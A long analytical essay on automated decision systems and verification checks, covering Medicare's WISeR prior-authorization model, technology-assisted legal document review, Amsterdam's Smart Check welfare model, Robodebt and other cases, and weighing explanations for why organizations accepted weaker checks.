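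The vendor gains money when a wrongful refusal goes uncontested, so its share of the loss under the cost rule is negative. The same was true of Michigan's agency when it made a false fraud finding. The law firm guide *CMS Payment Model Navigator* describes this payment arrangement as a departure from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict paying reviewers based on their decisions.

### Clinician review and accuracy audits

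Software alone may approve a WISeR request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington, states in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that "No patient is denied care by an algorithm." The review requirement resembles the state requirements that already applied to Cigna. The guide's instructions on refusals set no minimum time for the review and do not ask the clinician to form a view before seeing the software's output.

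CMS also audits samples of vendors' decisions to see whether they follow Medicare's coverage rules. A high rate of improper decisions lowers the vendor's quality score and can lead to a corrective action plan. The score also includes other measures, such as speed and surveys of doctors and patients, so good results on those can partly offset inaccurate decisions. Accuracy audits are still the most promising part of the design, because they can find wrongful refusals that no one contested. CMS has not published an error rate from these audits.

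A vendor must exempt doctors from the reviews if they submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% approved. It then spot-checks no more than 10 of their claims a year. Vendors do not have to pass a comparable test before they can refuse requests.

### First results and released records

The first study of WISeR, published in JAMA in October 2026, used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. The method is similar to the one Wu and Meyer used for Indiana. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives these reductions, relative to the trend elsewhere:

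| Treatment | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | 21% | 9% | 15% |
| Other WISeR treatments | 21% | 18% | About 20% |

Use did not fall for treatments that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but then dropped, which is good evidence that WISeR caused the decline in those it covered. The study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they did not get, or separate refusals from cases in which the doctor never requested authorization. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, suggested in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly. If they end up giving the same injections to nearly the same patients, the lasting effect will mostly be paperwork.

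The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the program and began publishing them in September 2026. According to EFF, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS expects within three days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Some refusals may reflect missing documents or unnecessary treatment rather than error, so the count does not show how many were wrong.

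According to the records, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the launch, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready. This protected patients from refusals by unfinished software but left no real check on waste.

A second release in October included CMS's own warnings to four of the six vendors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes warnings about 459 overdue decisions in New Jersey, decision letters the Arizona vendor had never sent, and "denial patterns that raise questions" at Virtix. The New Jersey vendor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona vendor blamed technical problems and a compressed schedule, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The letters show that CMS was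 watching the vendors and acting on complaints, but they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had once received in about two weeks.

Congress has not settled WISeR's future. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the program, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left it running. That law expires on December 11.

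### Signatures and state laws

A doctor who must sign off on refused claims can do so by reading the whole file, by glancing at a summary, or by approving fifty refusals at once. The patient gets the same letter whichever the doctor does. An insurer that has to cut costs can therefore keep the signature but reduce the time spent reading, without any explicit order, by giving doctors more cases than they have time to read. Patients and regulators will not notice unless they see records of how long the doctor took.

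Giving reviewers more time does not help if they have the wrong information or instructions. Indiana's reviewers worked from incomplete files, and Michigan's followed the software's faulty rule. A medical director who has only the claim codes and the predicted discharge date is working from a similarly incomplete file.

Since 2024, several states have tried to define the review more closely. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may not let a tool base its result solely on group data, a rule aimed at the problem with average lengths of stay. They must also review the tool's performance periodically, which makes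 the law one of the few that require some validation as well as a human decision.

An Arizona law passed in 2025 and effective in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner may audit how they use such systems. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington as a third WISeR state that prohibits refusals of care by AI alone.

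A doctor who signs a refusal after 1.2 seconds would have trouble claiming to have considered the patient's history, as California requires. But the California, Arizona and Texas laws don't set a minimum review time or require insurers to publish an error rate from a random sample of refusals. Federal law also largely keeps states from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage and in health plans that employers fund themselves, and WISeR vendors work under federal rules. The Texas ban may therefore protect a Texan with ordinary private insurance, but a Texan on traditional Medicare depends on CMS to check that a clinician really reviewed the refusal.

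## Two cases where testing came first: legal document review and Amsterdam's welfare model

In American civil cases, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, a process called discovery. Lawyers once read these documents one by one, but many now use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents and people read only a small part of them. The opposing side can make a company show how often this software is wrong, which few patients can make an insurer do. Amsterdam also tested a cheaper system, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and dropped it when the results were poor.

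### What keyword searches missed

Recall and precision measure how well a search worked. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of found documents that are relevant. A lawyer can measure precision by reading the results, but recall also depends on the relevant documents the search missed, which nobody has read.

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) and precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) in a large corporate lawsuit. The defense had put just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into an IBM search system. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and experienced paralegals turned them into keyword searches, revising each search until the lawyer was satisfied.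 The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request.

The researchers then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved but that seemed likely to contain relevant material. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results. Average recall over 40 requests was 20%, which was an upper limit because the researchers did not sample the whole collection. Average precision was 79%, so the lawyers had seen mostly relevant documents and concluded that the search was going well.

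Keyword searching was itself a cheap substitute for the human indexers who had cataloged documents by subject, and the lawyers in this case had relied on it without testing it. In a reply to the study, Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text retrieval, argued that the result was typical of existing systems. He thought the searchers could have found more by broadening their searches and accepting more irrelevant documents.

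### Sampling the discarded documents

The modern test of a document review uses the same idea. Suppose a company has 100,000 emails. Its lawyers label a few hundred as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which words distinguish the two groups and ranks the rest. The lawyers read from the top, and the software uses their decisions to improve the ranking. They stop when relevant emails become rare. By then they have selected 10,000 emails, of which 8,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%.

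The other 90,000 form the discard pile. The lawyers draw 1,500 of these at random, read them and find 30 that are relevant, or 2%. This figure is known as the elusion rate. If the sample is typical, the pile contains about 1,800 relevant emails, and recall is

8,000 / (8,000 + 1,800) = 82%

Given sampling error, recall is probably between 77% and 87%. At a minute per email, the test takes 25 hours, compared with 1,500 hours to read every email.

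A low elusion rate is not enough to show that a review was thorough. If the software had found only 200 relevant emails, the same 2% would mean a recall of 10%. The test also depends on the person reading the sample, who should not know which emails the software rejected.

### Software against manual review

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared technology-assisted review with human review. They used a 2009 government-sponsored research exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron to answer mock discovery requests. One team came from the University of Waterloo and another from H5, a company that searched with large numbers of narrow queries. Law students or professional reviewers had read samples of the same documents, and Grossman and Cormack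 used those samples to estimate how well the human reviewers would have done on the full collection.

| Subject of the request | Recall, manual | Recall, software-assisted | Precision, manual | Precision, software-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
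| Destroying or keeping documents | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Average | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

The software-assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Waterloo spent about 30 hours on each request, while one person reading a document a minute would have needed nearly 14,000 hours to read it all.

The average difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The study covers only two of the eleven teams. Grossman and Cormack chose them as the most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. The study shows that good software-assisted review can beat manual review, but it provides little evidence about an average product. The answer key was also imperfect. A senior lawyer who had advised the teams also settled disputes about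 relevance, which may have helped them. On the other hand, a manual reviewer's decision counted as correct unless a team appealed it.

Some of the reviewers' mistakes were plain carelessness. One professional marked an email as unrelated to football even though it asked a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two of the requests and judged the relevance of only 4% to be debatable.

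### From *Da Silva Moore* to *Rio Tinto*

Federal rules give the requesting side grounds to complain about a poor search. A lawyer must certify that a response follows a reasonable inquiry, and courts treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. The rules also require judges to limit discovery when its burden outweighs its likely benefit, so lawyers can legitimately use a cheaper search method if it finds enough of the relevant documents.

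In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal court approved technology-assisted review for the first time. Women who had worked in public relations were suing their employer for sex discrimination, and the case involved about three million emails. The company proposed to review only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, for $200,000, or about $5 each. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck refused to set the cutoff by budget before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would miss. The protocol he approved let the plaintiffs see the non-privileged documents used to train the software and required a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents at the end. Grossman and Cormack quote Peck's aim of better recall and precision "at a cost proportionate to the 'value' of the case" in *Selected Court Citations*. The plaintiffs still objected that the protocol set no standard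 of reliability, but a district judge upheld it.

Courts remained more lenient toward keyword searches. In 2013 litigation over its hip implants, Biomet used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before applying ranking software. Biomet estimated from samples that 0.55% to 1.33% of the excluded documents were relevant, compared with 1.37% to 2.47% of the original collection. At the midpoints of those ranges, the keywords had missed about two-fifths of the relevant documents. The plaintiffs asked Biomet to start again with the software. The judge refused to require this because it would cost millions of dollars, but allowed the plaintiffs to have the extra work done at their own expense.

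By the time of *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between mining companies, Peck considered it settled that courts would let a party use the software if it wished. He approved the protocol the two companies had agreed on. He also complained that some opponents and courts held the software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. A party might then avoid the software for fear that arguing over it would cost more than it saved.

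The evidence supported the complaint, since both older methods had done badly when researchers tested them. But a judge could also correct the imbalance by requiring tests of every method. A random sample of discarded documents measures recall equally well whether a program, a keyword list or a human reviewer discarded them.

The test also works for generative AI, which lawyers were using for review by 2025 and 2026. A language model classifies each document by following written instructions, so the lawyers may not need to label training examples. They can validate the result by the established method, in which people code a random sample and use it to calculate recall, precision and elusion. They need one sample for improving the instructions and a fresh one for the final test, because instructions tuned on one set of documents will perform better on that set than on others. The model's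 written explanation of each decision can help a lawyer spot a misunderstanding, but it does not show how many relevant documents the model missed.

The party using the software saves much more than the sample costs, and it pays for the sample partly because the other side may challenge the result. In a large commercial case, the other side has lawyers and experts who know what to ask for. A tenant suing over a deposit has the same right to object but is unlikely to hire a statistician to check the result.

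### The childcare benefits scandal and Smart Check

Amsterdam had no such opponent, but it had reason to avoid repeating a recent national disaster. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents for childcare benefits fraud, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Families fell into debt and poverty, and the entire government resigned in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that officials had used the same risk model to select addresses for other welfare checks.

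Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Its history is unusually well documented because the city gave several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and, in some cases, visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city's Smart Check model was meant to make the first selection instead of the caseworker, flagging fewer people and finding more real errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and said the model would keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.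 Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that preventing debt was the main aim, since people who receive too much must pay back the excess.

The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not age, gender or nationality. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one investigator would first confirm that a flagged application deserved attention, another would investigate it, and a third employee would make the final decision.

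### Testing the model for bias

Amsterdam ran the first version of its welfare model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

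Whether such a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
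| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

By the third measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because its flags against them were more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, correcting one of these gaps generally widens another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

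Amsterdam also applied the same bias test to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction from the model, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. In the standard version of this method, a case's weight is the number of cases that would share its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do. In an invented example, half of 1,000 past cases deserved investigation, and 400 of the applicants were non-Western. If the two facts were unrelated, 200 non-Western applicants would have deserved investigation. If the records contain 240, each counts as 200/240, or 0.83 of a case. Reweighting removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the corrected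 model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in simulated health data. Reweighting narrowed the gap between two groups' rates of missed cases, but when the group with more real cases was a minority, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of that group's cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

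### Objections from outside

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included welfare recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. Its members wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the council with "valuable input" on the design.

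Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighborhoods, worse off. Testing can partly address this objection, but the groups soon become too small to measure. De Zwart also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by the past behavior of others, and measuring error rates cannot settle that objection.

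### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

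Accounts differ on whether the model and the caseworkers were compared on the same applications. The article carried by the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which made such a comparison impossible. The city's register entry fits the second account better, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had labeled them. If the second account is right, the city compared the model with the caseworkers' earlier record, and a change in the mix of applicants could explain some of the difference.

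The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on people already under suspicion, much as lenders build scorecards only from applicants they accepted. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff score would easily have fixed the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

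Chance may have contributed to the gap. If 120 people were wrongly flagged and men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% gap would mean about 66 women and 54 men. That is a difference of 12, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 11. With more wrong flags, the same percentage would be stronger evidence of a real difference. A longer pilot could have narrowed the uncertainty, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months.

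### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is less than three months of the savings it had projected.

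Amsterdam was reasonable to stop a model that had failed to improve on caseworkers, but doing so left in place a process that the city's own test had found biased. A month earlier, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive had agreed with its audit office that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. It also promised that high-risk algorithms would be submitted to it for approval. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers too, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked the journalists why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Peck had made the same complaint about document review.

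### How common these conditions are

The childcare scandal increased Amsterdam's share of the loss under the cost rule. A needless investigation normally harms the applicant far more than the city, but after 2021 a biased algorithm could end a politician's career. This pressure varies, even within the Netherlands. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that only three of the nine met the auditors' basic requirements. The government had no such list until the auditors drew one up in 2021.

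Well-funded opponents are also rare outside large lawsuits. Someone refused welfare can usually appeal, but has no right to a random sample of other people's refusals and could seldom pay an expert to analyze one. A legal duty to test, like the soundness rule for credit scores that use age, can apply without a rich opponent or a recent scandal. After reviewing algorithms in the ten largest Dutch municipalities, Bits of Freedom (2025) called for a compulsory public register and the publication of impact assessments. These would help outsiders find systems worth questioning, but outsiders also need results from live use. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check still includes the claim, written for the pilot, that the system selects applications better than a staff member can.

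## What led organizations to accept weaker checks

Lenders, litigants and Amsterdam tested their cheaper systems, while Indiana, Michigan and Australia used theirs without adequate tests. The table compares the main cases on factors that might explain the difference.

| Case | Process replaced | Check removed or added | Expected saving | Who bore the loss from errors | How visible errors were | Years from launch to correction |
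|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Loan officer's judgment | Added: validation on past accounts | Credit losses down 20–30% (vendor's estimate) | Lender for bad loans, applicants for wrong refusals | Bad loans clear, wrong refusals hidden | Routine updates, about every 2 |
| Mortgage underwriting | Underwriter's review | Removed: some proof of income | Up to about $1,500 a loan | Loan buyers and borrowers | Low while house prices rose | About 12 |
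| Indiana welfare | County caseworker | Removed: one person responsible for each case | $500 million over ten years | Applicants | Many complaints, no error count | 2 |
| Michigan fraud findings | Examiner's decision | Removed: examiner, in most cases | Not published | Claimants | Low, since most never appealed | 2 to stop, 4 to finish reviewing |
| Robodebt | Compliance officer's inquiry | Removed: request to employer | A$1.2 billion before costs | Recipients, later the government | High from December 2016 | 4 |
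| Chicago's list of people | Officers' own knowledge | None added after version 1 | None stated | People on the list | Almost none | 6, then ended |
| Cigna's claim denials | Doctor reading the file | Reduced: seconds per claim | Doctors' time, no figure published | Patients | Low, since few appeal | Unresolved |
| Medicare's WISeR | Payment with little advance review | Added: review by paid vendors | Less unnecessary treatment | Patients and doctors | Audited, no error rate published | Unresolved, began January 2026 |
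| Legal document review | Lawyers reading everything, or keywords | Added: sample of discarded documents | Thousands of hours a request | Opposing party | Measurable by sampling | Within the lawsuit |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Caseworker's selection | Added: bias tests and a pilot | €2.4 million a year | Applicants and city politicians | Measured in the pilot | Under 1 |

### Seven proposed drivers

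Governments find it awkward to give up savings they have already counted in a budget, and Robodebt is the best example. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), puts the expected saving from the whole budget package at A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from matching incomes. The department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilots, in which only about 40% of people had made contact. Officials could therefore have expected to calculate most debts by averaging. They later found that they needed large numbers of temporary staff and would never reach the projected savings, but they kept going. Indiana's governor also promised a billion dollars in savings before the first county converted, twice the $500 million the state had calculated. However, Amsterdam gave up its projected savings within months,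 and Michigan published no target. Booked savings seem to better explain why operators ignored bad news than why they dropped a check in the first place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such estimates and give them to the finance department for testing.

More of the cases, including Indiana, Michigan, Robodebt, Chicago and the insurance denials, fit the idea that operators check less when the losses fall on people with little power to object. This idea also explains why checks are stronger in document review, where the opposing side has lawyers. Mortgages are an exception, because the investors who bought bad loans had plenty of money and lawyers but rarely saw the borrowers' files. Amsterdam's applicants had little power, but the city tested its model because a national scandal had made errors dangerous for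 politicians. How much operators check seems to depend on how much of the loss they expect to bear, as in the cost rule, and that share is often small because the people affected have little power.

Operators can also make it harder for people to check a system's decisions about them. Human Services deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the Robodebt letters, so that people would have to respond online. Its website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings from years before.

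Backlogs mattered in Australia and probably in Michigan, where the software reopened old claims, because the alternative to a weak check was no decision at all. But a backlog can contain less money than its size suggests. The Royal Commission pointed out that Australian staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, chosen as the likeliest to contain overpayments, and that these had probably yielded most of the money. In a hypothetical year with 100,000 mismatches, the 20,000 files that staff review might contain an average of A$2,000 in real debt, and the other 80,000 an average of A$100. The unreviewed files would be 80% of the total but hold only A$8 million of the A$48 million owed, and properly checking each one could easily cost more than A$100. Indiana had no comparable backlog of undecided cases. A backlog gives an operator reason to want a cheap method but not necessarily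 an untested one, since document review involves enormous amounts of unread material and its methods are still carefully tested.

The belief that computers are objective seems to influence the people who review decisions more than those who buy the systems. In *Technological Due Process*, a law article about American agencies, Citron (2008) argues that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right. The law would disqualify an officer with a financial stake in the case, but not one with this bias. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a British case in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating on English tests taken by foreign students. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office could not validate the results itself and began canceling visas without first getting an expert opinion. Experts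 later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%.

This explanation fits other cases poorly. Most police visits to the marked boxes in Los Angeles lasted less than a minute, and some courts held document-review software to a higher standard than keyword searches. Robodebt's designers made a different mistake by putting too much trust in annual tax records.

Officials in several cases relied on appeals to catch errors. Human Services did so explicitly, and in Michigan a federal court gave great weight to the right of appeal. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, when an Australian tribunal rejected a debt based on averaging, the department found other evidence for that person and otherwise ignored the ruling. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In Idaho, where a formula set Medicaid allowances for disabled people, the officials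 who heard appeals thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

A working appeals process also reduces the savings from automation, because the operator has to give reasons, disclose the data and pay someone to review the case, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Against Predictive Optimization*. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision. Reliance on appeals helps explain the benefit and insurance cases, but not the mortgage market or the Chicago case, in which people had no formal way to appeal a score.

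Vendor secrecy only partly explains the weaker checks. When the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state calculated the Medicaid allowances, it was told that the formula was a trade secret. After a court ordered its disclosure, the ACLU learned that the developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. Chicago never obtained the algorithm behind its list. But secrecy mainly hinders outsiders, because an operator that knows the right answers for past cases can find out how often a system errs without seeing the code. A lender can test a secret credit score against its own customers' repayments, and Michigan and Australia could have tested averaging on old claims.

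Operators usually lose experienced staff after accepting a weaker check, so the loss cannot explain that choice, though it can delay the correction of errors. Citron reports that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years of automating, and that Florida cut its workforce by 43%. Indiana transferred about two-thirds of its agency's employees to contractors. In Colorado, which automated benefits in 2004, eligibility workers stayed and noticed many of the errors. Programmers were slow to correct the rules, so workers entered fictitious data to get around them.

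### Rival explanations

Perhaps some governments wanted fewer recipients or more recoveries, whatever the method cost. Debt reduction was the second priority in the manifesto of the Australian coalition that won power in 2013, and Scott Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Ministers continued to defend Robodebt in 2017, after newspapers had reported many false debts. This explanation overlaps with cost savings, because "savings" can mean cheaper administration, which Indiana expected, or money recovered from recipients, which made up most of Robodebt's projected savings. A government that wants to recover many small debts also needs a cheap method, or it will spend more than it collects.

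The two explanations predict different behavior when the cheap method becomes expensive. Australian ministers kept using it even as the department hired extra staff, which fits the political explanation better. But that explanation does not fit mortgage companies, which dropped income checks while trying to make more loans, not fewer.

Organizations may also have accepted weaker checks because of ordinary bad management. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) concluded that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of Robodebt's problems. Some of these problems were unrelated to averaging. For example, the software could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article on automation in government, attributes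 wrong rules in benefit systems more often to mistakes and inattention than to malice.

Colorado is the best evidence for this view. Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into its benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that were not in the law. Another gave food stamps to students who did not qualify, which would not have been part of a plan to save money. The federal government sought more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps.

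But the operator's share of the loss can affect which mistakes it corrects. Citron observes that officials may study the algorithm if a terrorist gets past an airline watch list, but probably will not if the list flags a four-year-old. A newspaper reported Colorado's cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007. Such a rule may have entered the system through carelessness, but the low cost to the state helps explain why it stayed. Testing also takes time and money, so a tight budget can cause bad management.

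The main change under Robodebt was that officers no longer investigated a discrepancy before the department demanded money. The human process may have been no better checked, only less documented, and Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that Robodebt did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the old manual process. However, that comparison does not account for the loss of the officers' investigation.

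This explanation is largely right about validation. Few organizations had ever measured the accuracy of their loan officers, caseworkers or document reviewers, and Amsterdam found bias when it tested its staff. But the explanation is mostly wrong about case checks. Indiana's caseworkers asked for missing papers, and Australian officers called employers. In Michigan, findings made by software alone held up much less often than those that also involved an investigator.

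### Why a record of failures is not enough

Auditors, lawyers and reporters investigate failures, while a cheap system that works well may leave little record. Suppose that 1,000 agencies automate a decision and 200 of them drop an important check. Scandals follow at 60 of those 200 agencies (30%) and at 8 of the other 800 (1%). A researcher who studies all 68 scandals will find a missing check in 88% of them and may conclude that automation nearly always lowers the verification bar, even though only 20% of the agencies dropped a check.

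Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. This is a sensible way to classify failures, which was their purpose, but it cannot be used to measure how common failures are. Selecting only failures can make them seem more common than they are, but the number of known failures may also be too low, because wrong police forecasts and wrongful loan refusals rarely come to light.

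Adding a few successes does not solve the problem. Document review and Smart Check are well known partly because people tested them unusually thoroughly. There are also too few cases to separate the effects of powerless claimants, promised savings and reliance on appeals, which often occur together.

A better study would begin with a complete list of systems that organizations adopted over a given period, including those they later abandoned, and draw a random sample. About 100 systems would be enough to estimate, to within roughly 10 percentage points, the share that lowered the verification bar. For each system, researchers would record the checks and costs before and after automation. They would also ask experts to decide a random set of old and new cases again, without telling them which ones software had decided. Comparing places that automated early with places that automated later,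 as Wu and Meyer did in Indiana, would help separate the effect of the system from other changes.

Such a study needs a list that most governments do not have, and a sample as small as the Dutch auditors' nine algorithms cannot give a precise rate.

### Three general accounts

Writing about legal procedure, Citron argues that the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, as courts usually apply it, gives the wrong results for software. Hiring an expert to find out why a program refused a claim is expensive, but once programmers correct the fault, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost.

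Suppose the expert costs $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. A court that considers only this claim will refuse to require the expert. If the same faulty rule would also deny $3,000 each to 1,000 other people, spending the $50,000 would prevent about $3 million in losses. Citron wants courts to count these later cases, and wants agencies to look for faults themselves instead of leaving claimants to prove them.

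Citron argues that letting people sue for damages after a programming error is not enough, because such errors are predictable and agencies can guard against them. Colorado's 900 wrong rules support her argument. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a later suit was enough when prison staff negligently lost an inmate's mail, because the state could not have held a hearing before an unpredictable mistake.

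Citron's account fits Michigan and Australia less well because it focuses on programmers who distort a policy when they turn it into code, whereas those two agencies had chosen the faulty rules themselves. An expert who confirmed that the code matched the policy would not have prevented the false debts. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to scoring systems, which they thought regulators should be able to test and individuals should be able to challenge.

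Wang and colleagues criticize a narrower group of systems. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports and articles, found 47 examples and studied eight that were in use, well documented and especially consequential. They then assessed each against seven possible flaws:

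- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
- The data may measure something else, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge.
- Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
- Error rates may differ between groups in ways that no technical change can fix.
- People may be unable to contest decisions.
- People may learn to manipulate the inputs.

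The researchers found at least partial or indirect evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them before use instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterward.

Supporters of prediction have two main replies. Jon Kleinberg and others argue that some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a prediction. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real policy problem that simple. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that the bureaucratic rules prediction would replace are crude and that agencies seldom test them. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but say that agencies could test their rules and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning.

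Several of the seven flaws also affect human decisions. Judges cannot see the future either, and defendants can try to manipulate them. Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative avoids its flaws without causing other serious harm, so it still matters how well people make the same decisions. Their definition also excludes PredPol, which makes predictions about places, Indiana's system, which used rules written by people, and Robodebt, which used fixed arithmetic to estimate past income. Much of the worst harm in the table therefore came from systems their argument does not cover, though requiring developers to show that those systems worked would have been useful too.

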